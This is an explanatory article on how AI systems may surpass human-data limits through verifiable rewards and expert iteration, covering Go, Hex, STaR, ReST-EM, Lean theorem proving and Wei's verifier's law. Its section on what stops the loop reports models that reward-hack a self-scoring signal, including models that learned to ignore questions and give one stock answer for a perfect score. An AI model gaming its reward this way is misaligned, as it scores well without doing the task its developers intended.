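# Verifiable rewards and expert iteration: how AI systems learn past the limits of human data

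## Why learning from human data is expected to slow near human level

AI systems that write, program and solve mathematical problems learn mainly by imitating what people have written or done and by trial and error, with a score for each attempt. Imitation has produced fast progress because people had already done the difficult work and left a record of it. Many forecasters expect that progress to slow once a system is about as good as the people whose work it copies. Trial and error has no such obvious limit, but it needs a reliable score, and for much human work nobody knows how to define one.

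### Imitation and reward

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, described the training in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The model receives, say, the first four words of a passage and has to predict the fifth. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. After a few trillion words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers call this stage pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Part of this is also imitation, in which the model learns to predict answers that experts wrote.

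When a model is trained to predict human text, the correct answer is whatever word the author wrote, and the training does not measure whether the text is true or good. If the author made a mistake in the fourth line of a proof, a model that predicted the valid step would score worse than one that predicted the mistake.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with a score, called the reward, instead of by comparison with text a person wrote. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define it as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. In the version that companies now apply to language models, the model writes many long attempts at, for example, a mathematics problem whose answer the developer already knows. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the score comes from running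 the code on a batch of inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. A procedure that scores answers in this way is called a verifier. It needs no demonstration of how to reach the answer, and an attempt that succeeds by a method no teacher would have used scores just as well.

A system's policy is the part that chooses what to do or write next; for a language model, the policy is the model itself. Training by imitation makes the policy more likely to do what people did, while training by reward makes it more likely to do whatever scored well.

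A reward based only on human opinion can also limit what a system learns. Silver and Sutton describe the usual arrangement, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has tried it. A system that learns from such ratings cannot find a strategy that the raters undervalue. In one of their examples, an expert can read a cake recipe and predict that the cake will be good, or somebody can eat the cake and report how it was. Only a reward based on the eater's report can favor a recipe that the expert would have rejected.

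### The catch-up argument

Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go, gives a fairly full version of the argument in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). The essay rejects the strongest form of the argument but sets it out carefully, starting with how AI developers currently improve their training data.

Suppose a model does financial analysis about as well as a second-year student. Its developer can get better examples in several fairly cheap ways. It can filter out the worst of the data it already has. It can buy examples from experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI models to learn from, and Scale AI, which sells training data, has moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts. The developer can also record people at work, or turn things people have built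 into exercises, as the startup Mechanize does with real software. In all these cases the skill already exists, in someone's head or in something they made, and the developer pays only to extract it.

Once a model is as good as the best analysts alive, filtering human data no longer helps, because the best examples are no better than what the model already produces. The developer also can't hire anyone better to write new ones. Similarly, existing software can only teach a system to build software as good as what exists. To improve the model further, the developer has to make examples better than any it can find, which takes a lot of computing time and some way of telling that they really are better. Each further improvement takes a research effort, whereas earlier ones only required hiring contractors. The predicted fall in the rate of progress at about this point is called the catch-up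 slowdown.

The argument is stronger if better data drove much of the progress so far. Forecasters often extend the trend in "algorithmic progress", the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that a large part of that fall came from better data. If so, the trend reflects models catching up with humans, and extending it beyond human level will overestimate the speed of progress. If better algorithms caused most of the fall, running out of useful human data matters less. The size of the slowdown depends a good deal on this split, which Forethought does not quantify, but it expects the slowdown to be fairly minor. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says a shortage of data may slow progress without fundamentally blocking it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck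 could slow the superintelligence race* predicts that such obstacles will significantly slow the fastest timelines.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean several things, and Forethought's essay sorts them into three.

A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of the same data, such as another million encyclopaedia articles. A shortage of quality means the data show the right skill at too low a standard. For example, a developer might have plenty of mathematics homework but want an expert's worked solutions to hard problems. A shortage of coverage means the data do not show the skill at all. A developer might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no recording of anyone building one.

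Shortages of quantity, coverage and quality in human data need different remedies. A billion more average blog posts would add quantity without improving on the best existing example, and recordings of ordinary office workers would improve coverage without raising the standard. The argument that learning slows near human level is mainly about quality, but the coverage of human data is also limited. People have written millions of posts, tutorials and pieces of code about the techniques inside today's AI systems, but no such material will exist for a new technique when a machine first invents it.

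Evidence that progress is slowing is not necessarily evidence of a limit at human level. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing, and that most of the data sources that could improve a strong system were used up or soon would be. In an interview, Ord recalled press reports from late 2024 that a new OpenAI model, later released as GPT-4.5, had disappointed the company despite using ten times the computing power of GPT-4. He noted that the story is disputed. Even if it is true, it is weak evidence for a limit at human level, because good text may have been running short. Ord also estimates that each halving of the error in next-word prediction has always taken about a million times as much computing. That relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, so returns would look poor at any level of skill.

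### The human-data ceiling

The human-data ceiling is the level of skill in the best work that humans have produced or could readily demonstrate. Pure imitation is expected to approach this level but not much exceed it. Forethought, which calls it the "human-quality ceiling", concedes that the concept is vague. A skilled undergraduate's demonstrations fall below the ceiling and a future superintelligence's would be above it, but it is hard to say exactly where between them the ceiling lies. Each skill also has its own ceiling.

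The board game Go provided a clear test of the limits of learning from human data. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced the program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind (2017), the company that built it, explained that for some problems human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The researchers trained two neural networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of strong human players from an archive of their games. The other began with random moves and learned only from games against itself, with the win or loss as its reward. The human-trained player was stronger at first, and it stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but within 24 hours of training the self-taught player was beating it. This is what one would expect if professionals' moves are good but not the best available.

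This result applies only to imitation on its own. An earlier version of AlphaGo learned first from human games and then improved through self-play, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Another version that drew on human data won 60 out of 60 online games against top professionals. Human examples did not limit either program to human level once a reward for winning was added. A language model that goes through pre-training and then reinforcement learning follows roughly the same order, but the rules of Go settle who has won, and no such rule exists for most of what people want from a language model.

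Genewein and colleagues propose a thought experiment about this limit outside games. Suppose a modern model were trained on as much text as today, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They find it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, since the text would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. Nobody has run this experiment, and far too little pre-Newtonian text exists to do so. It still illustrates the worry that a model might know everything the people who wrote its training text knew, yet have no way to test an idea that none of them had.

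### Why the ceiling is not strict

A system that only imitates can nonetheless end up better than its teachers, in at least two ways.

A model trained on human data can combine the skills of many people. Silver and Sutton point out that a single language model writes poetry, solves physics problems, helps with medical diagnosis and summarises legal documents, and that no single person does all of that competently. This breadth matters most for questions that fall between fields, because the few people who know one field well tend to know little of the other. It is much less clear whether combining known skills can also produce concepts that are new to everyone. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the superhuman performance of current models comes only from speed and memory.

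A model trained on human data can also make fewer mistakes than the people it copies. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, lists several routes past human level, including one in which a system learns general reasoning skills from people and then applies them faster and with a lower error rate. Suppose a hundred people multiply the same two large numbers, and each has a one-in-five chance of a slip. About eighty will get the right product, and the other twenty answers will scatter. A model that has learned these proportions and gives the most likely answer, instead of drawing one at random, will be right nearly every time on questions like this, compared with four times in five for each person.

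Averaging many people's answers corrects errors only when people make different ones. If most people make the same mistake, the most likely answer is wrong. Silver and Sutton worry that a system that learns to reason as people do may inherit people's shared false assumptions. Averaging also cannot supply an answer that nobody had, such as a proof of a theorem that no one in the group could prove. So a system trained on human data can pass human level much more easily when the right answer is already somewhere in the data, even if it is rare or surrounded by noise, than when it is missing.

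### Where answers are cheap to check

The proposed way past the ceiling relies on some problems having right answers that are much easier to recognise than to find. According to the essay *Human, All Too Human*, it requires exploration, meaning attempts at things no one has demonstrated, and feedback from reality about which attempts succeeded. With both, a developer can make data better than any it started with.

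Checking a Sudoku solution is easier than finding one. Solving a hard puzzle may take an experienced player half an hour. Checking the finished grid takes a minute or two, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are still in place. A child who could not solve the puzzle can check the grid, and so can a very short computer program.

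Suppose a program has learned from a book of easy puzzles and solves only one hard puzzle in fifty. If it tries ten thousand hard puzzles, it will produce about two hundred correct grids and 9,800 wrong ones, and the check will pick out the correct ones without help from anyone who can solve hard puzzles. Those two hundred grids are better training examples than anything in the book. The developer can train the program on them, so that it solves more than one in fifty, and then repeat the process. Researchers call this loop expert iteration.

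Silver and Sutton give a similar example from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. Formal proofs are written in a language that lets a small program check every step. By trial and error against the checker, AlphaProof then generated about a hundred million more, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. This result is good evidence that the system learned something from the new proofs, but people have already solved olympiad problems, so it does not by itself show that AlphaProof is better than the best human mathematicians.

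Most work is harder to check than a Sudoku. Tests can check a program, but it may pass them without doing what its users need. A business strategy, a history book or a plan for a clinical trial has no quick check, and the people best able to judge one are often those who could have written it. How much human work can be checked easily and reliably enough for a system to keep improving after it matches the people it learned from? Where no such check exists, does progress stall near the human level, or can another training signal take its place?

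## Expert iteration: search, keep what works, imitate it, repeat

The loop that improved the Sudoku solver comes from research on board games and predates its first use on language models by several years. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced it as expert iteration and tested it on Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect left to right. Hex suits this method because its rules are simple, every game has exactly one winner, and a computer can play out a game quickly.

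### The algorithm in Hex

The system consists of two programs, an apprentice and an expert. The apprentice, also called the policy, is a neural network that takes a position and immediately gives a probability for each possible move. The expert is much slower because it searches ahead from the position, using the apprentice's probabilities to decide which lines of play to examine.

1. Start with any apprentice, even an untrained one.
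2. Build an expert by adding a search procedure to the apprentice.
3. Have the apprentice play against itself, and collect positions from those games.
4. Run the expert on each position and record which moves it prefers.
5. Train a new apprentice to predict the expert's preferences from the position alone.
6. Build a new expert around the new apprentice, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 is ordinary imitation, but the examples come from a stronger version of the learner rather than from human games.

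In Hex the expert used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating games. From the current position it ran 10,000 simulations. Each one followed promising moves through positions that the search had already visited, then finished the game with random moves and recorded the winner. At every visited position, the search picked the move *a* with the highest value of

score(a) = r(a)/n(a) + c·√(log N / n(a)) + w·p(a)/(n(a) + 1)

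Here N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(a) is how many of them played move *a*, and r(a) is how many of those ended in a win. The apprentice's probability for the move is p(a), and c and w are constants. The first term favours moves that have won often, the second favours moves with few trials, and the third favours moves to which the apprentice gives a high probability. The third term shrinks as n(a) grows, so a mistake in the apprentice's probabilities matters less as results accumulate.

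With the apprentice's advice, the search won 97% of games against the same search without it. Consulting the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered much less, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

Anthony and colleagues also compared two ways of recording the expert's preferences. One network learned to predict the single move the expert chose, and the other learned the share of simulations the expert spent on each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the first. When two moves are nearly equal, their shares are nearly equal too, so training penalizes confusing them only lightly. Training can therefore focus on positions where the choice matters.

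A new apprentice can at best match the expert it copies, so the gain from one round depends on how much stronger the expert is than the old apprentice and on how well the new apprentice copies it. In the Hex runs, the gap was large enough and the copying good enough that late apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final expert won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. Versions of MoHex, which used hand-written rules to discard bad moves, had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. The games were played on a 9×9 board, smaller than tournament boards, and a newer and considerably stronger MoHex was not available, so Anthony and colleagues claimed only that their program was competitive with the best.

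### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues independently developed the same algorithm for Go. In every position of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero's network proposes move probabilities, and a tree search guided by them produces better ones, from which the program picks its move. After the game, the network trains to match the search's probabilities for each position and to predict who won. The search can then stop at a position and use the network's prediction of the winner, where the Hex version used random playouts. A better network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for the next round of training.

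Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training as their Hex program. AlphaGo Zero also had two safeguards that theirs lacked. A new version replaced the old one as expert only after beating it, and the program added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search so that the search might try any legal move. Without noise or something similar, a move that the network rates near zero might never come up in a search. It would then never enter the training data, and the network would have no examples from which to revise its rating.

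After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than every earlier version.

Its successor, AlphaZero, used one design for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and dropped some techniques specific to Go, such as exploiting the board's symmetries. It still slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), which calls it the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading chess program that it defeated. AlphaZero could win with roughly 1/900 as many positions because its network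 had learned which ones were worth examining.

### Why there is no human cap

A system can learn by imitating itself if it has a slow method that is more reliable than its immediate answers. A child who does not know 7 × 8 can work it out without being told, by adding up seven eights on paper to get 56. Once the child has memorised the result, longer multiplications that were too laborious before become manageable on paper. In expert iteration, tree search corresponds to the work on paper, and training the network corresponds to memorising.

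A network trained to imitate professionals has a fixed target. In expert iteration, the network learns to imitate the moves it finds with the help of search, so the target improves as the network does. The network can keep learning as long as search finds better moves than it proposes unaided, whereas imitating its own unaided moves would not improve it. No step depends on how well people play, because the new information comes from the rules of the game, which determine what each move leads to and who has won.

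The loop still has other limits. Play cannot improve beyond perfect, the network may be too small to store what the search finds, and finding moves the network does not already propose may eventually take too much computation. But there is no reason for these limits to fall at the level of the best human players, and in Go, chess and shogi they evidently did not.

### Which problems the loop can reach

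A language model has no opponent to play against, so the usual version of the loop replaces tree search with the cruder method from the Sudoku example, in which the model makes many attempts and a verifier keeps the correct ones. Whether this works for a given problem depends on how often the model already solves it.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of its tries. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so for this problem pass@1 is 2% and pass@100 is about 87%. For a problem the model solves once in a million tries, pass@100 is about 0.01%.

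| Chance of success per try | Average number of successes in 100 tries | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 99.997% |
| 2% | 2 | 87% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

Retraining can help with the 2% problem but will rarely help with the one-in-a-million problem. In 100 tries, the 2% problem yields about two correct answers. If training on them raises the success rate to 10%, the next 100 tries yield about ten, and the chance of getting none is under one in 30,000. The one-in-a-million problem almost always yields 100 wrong answers. The verifier rejects them all, so the model has no example to imitate and its success rate doesn't change. More sampling is a poor remedy, since an 87% chance of solving this problem would take about two million tries.

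An easier problem can help, however, if it teaches something the harder one needs. Suppose the model solves a problem of middling difficulty once in 10,000 tries. If training on the 2% problem raises that to once in 200, the chance of solving it within 100 tries goes from 1% to 39%, and training on its solutions may make a still harder problem solvable. The loop reaches the one-in-a-million problem only if a chain of intermediate problems leads there and each one makes the next noticeably easier. These rates are invented, and only experiments can show how much training on one problem really helps a model with another.

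### STaR

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was among the first papers to run the loop on a language model. The researchers used GPT-J, which has six billion weights and is small by current standards. They had thousands of questions with known answers, but almost no worked solutions. They showed the model about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer to every question. They kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer and fine-tuned the model on it, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. The improved model then wrote new reasoning for the next round. Each round of training started again from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

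The results on addition closely resemble the chain of intermediate problems. The model was generally bad at adding numbers of a given length until it became good at adding numbers one digit shorter. Then the loop got stuck, because a problem the model fails on every try gives it nothing to train on.

To fix this, the researchers showed the model the right answer to a problem it had failed and asked for reasoning that leads there. They then deleted the hint and trained on the reasoning as if the model had found it unaided. With this trick, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in one round, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, against 76.3% for a model trained on answers without reasoning. The trick requires a known answer, so it can't help with problems nobody has solved.

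On a multiple-choice test of common sense, STaR brought GPT-J to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. GPT-J trained only to give answers reached 60.0%. The gain on school-level math word problems was smaller, from 5.8% to 10.7%. The loop also needs a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start improving even on addition.

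### Expectation and maximization

A year later, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to larger models at Google DeepMind. Its method, ReST-EM, is a version of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates two steps until the result stops improving.

In the expectation step, the model wrote 32 answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, or 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming exercises. A program scored each answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with the known result or running tests on the code. The researchers kept up to ten correct answers per problem. In the maximization step, they fine-tuned the original model to predict these answers.

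The mathematics explains what the loop can and cannot do. If p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and r(x,y) is the score, the ideal new model has probabilities

q(y|x) ∝ r(x,y) · p(y|x)

In the ideal case, wrong answers score 0 and their probability falls to 0. The probabilities of correct answers keep the same proportions to one another and grow until they add up to 100%. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, every correct answer becomes 50 times as likely. An answer that started with zero probability stays at zero. Real training falls far short of this ideal because one set of weights must handle thousands of problems, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

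On new problems from the MATH collection, accuracy rose by about six percentage points for both the smaller and the larger model, and the gains on APPS were similar. Singh and colleagues also took about 5,000 questions that the model had solved at least once and trained one copy on a single human solution to each, and another on a single solution by the model. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better. They suggest that a model's own solutions are closer to the way it already writes, which would make them easier to learn from. That doesn't make them better mathematics, and people had already solved all these problems.

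Most of the improvement came early. On MATH, later rounds added little, and on APPS the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting. APPS had only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. Repetition still helped somewhat on MATH, where three rounds reached 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. The model gained most on problems it had originally solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and less on those below 25%. This fits with how sampling works, since a problem the model solves 2% of the time has about a 50% chance of going unsolved in 32 tries.

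### Expert iteration against other methods

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such results reflect a weakness of this simple recipe and whether a more sophisticated learning algorithm would get further. They used two Llama 2 models, of 7 and 13 billion weights, mostly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They mainly compared expert iteration, with 96 samples per question, to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that adjusts the model continually according to the scores of its latest answers.

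Expert iteration and PPO performed similarly. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on human solutions got 41% of problems right, which rose to 48% with expert iteration and to between 43% and 46% with variants of PPO. When the model had not trained on human solutions, PPO did slightly better on GSM8K and expert iteration did much better on a second, easier set. Rewarding correct intermediate steps did not help, nor did using a separate model trained to predict which answers were right. Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds when the model had trained on human solutions, and after four or five when it had not.

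Pass@96, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 96 tries, changed much less than accuracy on a single try. Most models of the same size scored within about three points of the best. Expert iteration brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 80%, but a model trained only briefly on human solutions reached 76%. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that none of the methods led the models to explore much beyond what they had already learned from human text, and that finding ways to make them explore was fundamental to progress in reasoning.

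Their runs without human solutions test the human-data ceiling more directly. Expert iteration raised the 13-billion-parameter model's pass@96 from 27% to 83%, and the same model trained on human solutions got 84%. The 7-billion model reached only 45%, against 72% with human solutions. These results show that removing human demonstrations from the loop is not enough to do better than training on them. But the models are small and the problems easy, so the results are little evidence of what a much stronger model would find with more search.

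### Search alone or search with retraining

A developer with a fixed amount of computing time can use it to retrain the model or to search for longer. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a study by OpenAI, compared the two in formal mathematics, using a model with 774 million weights that wrote proofs in a language called Lean. The search was closer to the one in Hex than to plain sampling. The model proposed several next steps for an unfinished proof, Lean applied them, and the search continued from the unfinished proof that the model estimated was closest to completion. The model had learned to make this estimate from earlier searches.

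The researchers ran the loop on about 25,000 statements from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Over eight rounds of retraining, the share of unseen library statements that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Expert iteration proved more statements than a version that kept searching with the first model without retraining, and its lead widened as computing time increased. Retraining also uses computing time, so the researchers estimated how the search-only version would have done with that time added to its budget. Expert iteration still proved more. The estimate extends a fitted curve and doesn't come from a separate run, but the gap was large.

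People had already proved all the library statements, and the first model had trained on those proofs. But by the ninth iteration, more than 90% of the training data came from the model's own searches. The average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0, and it was proving about 2,000 more of the training statements than at the start. Polu and colleagues attribute the gains to new proofs of old statements and to the model becoming able to prove slightly harder statements at each round.

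To test the second explanation, they wrote a program that generates inequalities without proofs, 800 at each of seven levels of difficulty. The model received human proofs for only 100 separate, easy inequalities. Search without retraining solved none of the hardest inequalities, however many attempts it made. Expert iteration solved only six of the 800, but the model had never seen a proof of that difficulty, so it could only have solved them by working up through the easier levels.

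The whole procedure took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100, a graphics processor then common in AI research. The finished model still could not reliably chain more than two or three difficult reasoning steps, and the researchers judged it very far from the level of the best school-age competitors. AlphaProof and later provers have taken the same loop much further.

### What stops the loop

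Expert iteration improves a model when search finds better answers than the model gives unaided, when there are problems at every level of difficulty as the model improves, and when the verifier accepts only good answers. Research from 2025 and 2026 describes many loops in which the model stopped improving or got worse, and in most of them at least one of these conditions was not met.

If search only samples from the model, there is little reason to think it is better than the model. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that such methods work by "sharpening", which means moving probability towards good answers that the model could already produce. The formula for ReST-EM predicts this, and a model that has finished sharpening gains nothing from another round. In *EvoCoT* (2025), models wrote reasoning for questions whose answers they could see and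 then trained on it. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved its average score on several mathematics tests from 63.6 to 66.7 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Another rose from 51.2 to 53.5 and then fell to 52.9. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, was getting worse by its second round, possibly because it could not write good enough reasoning to learn from even when given the answers.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has absorbed what it can learn from its own data, further training amounts to self-distillation, in which the model copies its own outputs. Earlier theoretical work had proved that repeated self-distillation narrows the range of solutions a model can represent. Training can still look successful, because the score on a single try may rise even as answers become less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem falls. *Self-Improvement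 Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a growing number of reports that a model's other abilities deteriorate while its training score keeps rising. However, Singh and colleagues found no major losses when they tested their models on 23 unrelated reasoning tasks, perhaps because they went back to the original model before each round of training.

Self-play in Go and Hex mostly avoids gaps in difficulty because the opponent is always about as good as the player, so there are always games to win and games to lose. Polu and colleagues point out that a theorem prover has no such opponent, so when a statement is too hard for it, nothing generates an easier one. They tried to fill the gap by translating 327 competition exercises into Lean by hand, and the model eventually proved 100 of them. They thought it did not prove more because the exercises were too thinly spread in difficulty. People therefore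 have to supply the intermediate problems or build a system that can.

Even a good range of problems can produce a poor set of training examples, because easy problems contribute more correct answers. From 100 tries each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes 90 correct answers and a problem it solves 2% of the time contributes two, so unless the developer intervenes, the model mostly practises what it can already do. Singh and colleagues limited each problem to ten answers to prevent this. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran STaR and ReST-EM for five rounds on medical exam questions with a small model. Accuracy rose and then fell under both methods, and the paper tentatively attributes the fall to overfitting on easy examples. A variant that collected more of the difficult examples improved in every round, though by less each time. Both papers used a fixed set of problems,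 so they are better evidence that gains run out on a fixed set than that they run out in every loop.

A verifier that accepts bad answers does more damage in a loop than in a single test, because the next model learns from whatever gets through. A check on the final answer accepts lucky guesses along with good reasoning. STaR's commonsense test had five options per question, so a random guess was right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues tried making the model's answers more varied, which should have helped it explore, but this mostly produced right answers with wrong reasoning and led to a worse model. Lean does not have this weakness, since it checks each step of the proof.

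The worst failures occur when a model scores its own answers. The survey describes experiments that rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples agreed on. At first this improved both the model and the quality of its scoring, but prolonged training led to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure, and then to a sudden collapse in performance. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* cites a case in which models trained on agreement with themselves learned to ignore the question and give one stock answer every time, which earned a perfect score for agreement.

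## The verifier: what checking costs and what its errors do

Expert iteration relies on checking being much less work than solving, because the loop has to check every attempt, including the failures. The generation-verification gap is the difference between the work needed to produce a correct answer and the work needed to confirm that an answer is correct. The gap is large for a Sudoku and close to zero for some other tasks, and for some tasks checking takes more work than solving.

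### Where checking is cheaper

When solving a problem requires search, checking a solution usually takes much less work than finding one. If someone looking for a proof has ten plausible next steps at each point, most of which lead nowhere, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps. A good mathematician ignores nearly all of them but still tries a great many, while a proof checker has to confirm only the 20 steps of the finished proof.

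Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it, or more. Adding two 900-digit numbers involves no search, because each column of digits fixes the next digit of the sum, so the obvious way to check the answer is to do the addition again. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses this example in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, alongside others where checking takes more work than solving. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, since a writer can make a claim in ten words and the checker may have to find and read a source for it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

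The size of the gap also depends on how thorough the check has to be. Wei says that a team of engineers needs years to write the software behind a site like Instagram, while a layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. The layperson can check what a visitor sees, but would probably miss a security hole or a fault that appears only when millions of people use the site at once.

### The comparison with P and NP

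Computer scientists study a related asymmetry. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same, though most computer scientists expect them to differ. If they do, then for some kinds of problems, including Sudoku on larger and larger grids, no program can solve every case quickly, even though checking a finished grid stays quick.

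This gives some reason to think that the gap would sometimes remain even with the best possible method. The theory concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so we can infer little from it about any particular problem that a model has to solve. For example, a computer program can solve an ordinary 9×9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a page that includes a longer version of the essay, Wei adds that his claim doesn't address how long an AI system would take to solve a problem, and that it also covers tasks outside computing, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction.

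Many problems that developers train on do not usefully fit the definition of NP either. The answer to a competition mathematics problem might be 204, and a checker cannot tell from the number alone whether it is right. In the blog post *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim argues that without an answer key, checking such an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the checker would need the derivation.

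### Answer keys and test suites

A developer can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, checking the competition problem means comparing two numbers. With a good set of tests, a computer can check a program by running it, which is much faster than reading the code. Once someone has solved the problem or written the tests, checking each attempt takes almost no work. Kim calls the answer key "privileged information" because only the verifier has it, not the model.

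But an answer key requires someone to have solved the problem already. The developer can train a model on thousands of solved problems and hope that the skill carries over to unsolved ones, but the key cannot check answers to those. Tests and proof checkers, however, can check a program or proof that no one has written before. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Someone can measure a proposed arrangement without knowing the best one, and see whether it beats the record. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best, works on problems of this kind.

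Learning past the limits of human data can require a verifier that works without an answer key, because no key exists for a problem no one has solved.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's account

According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. The law also predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

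- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a developer can check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions, and does more than sort them into right and wrong.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a November 2025 post that Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Karpathy thinks verifiability is now the best predictor of which tasks AI will do well, because it determines how far a system can "practice" a task. He says the environment must let the system start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic score. Starting again is a useful addition to Wei's list. For example, the outcome of a company merger may be clear within a few years, but a system can't repeat the same merger thousands of times.

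In a longer copy of the post on MarketNews, Karpathy says that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while trained neural networks automate what people can verify. On tasks without a check, the networks have to improve through imitation or through skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. He thinks this explains why progress is uneven, with mathematics and code well ahead of creative and strategic work.

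The second half of Wei's law is hard to refute. If AI has not solved some checkable task, a defender can reply that the task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. Wei also gives a firmer version, in which every solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within the next few years. Factoring the product of two large primes comes close to being a counterexample. The answer certainly exists, and anyone can check a proposed one by multiplying the factors, which takes a computer an instant. Yet much of the encryption on the internet depends on nobody being able to find the factors. Factoring has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, because a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. This example is therefore consistent with the law only if the fifth property is required, but most of the benchmarks Wei cites in support of the law lack it too.

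The first half of the law, on ease of training, is more clearly incomplete. STaR got stuck on long sums, which were easy to check, because the model never got one right. Ease of training therefore depends on the model's success rate as well as on the verifier.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks of the past ten years, and that virtually all of them have the first four properties. But he says a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so his sample has almost no hard-to-check tasks for comparison. In a review of 2025, Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks, which are "almost by construction verifiable environments" that AI companies can easily train for. A rising score may therefore reflect practice on very similar problems.

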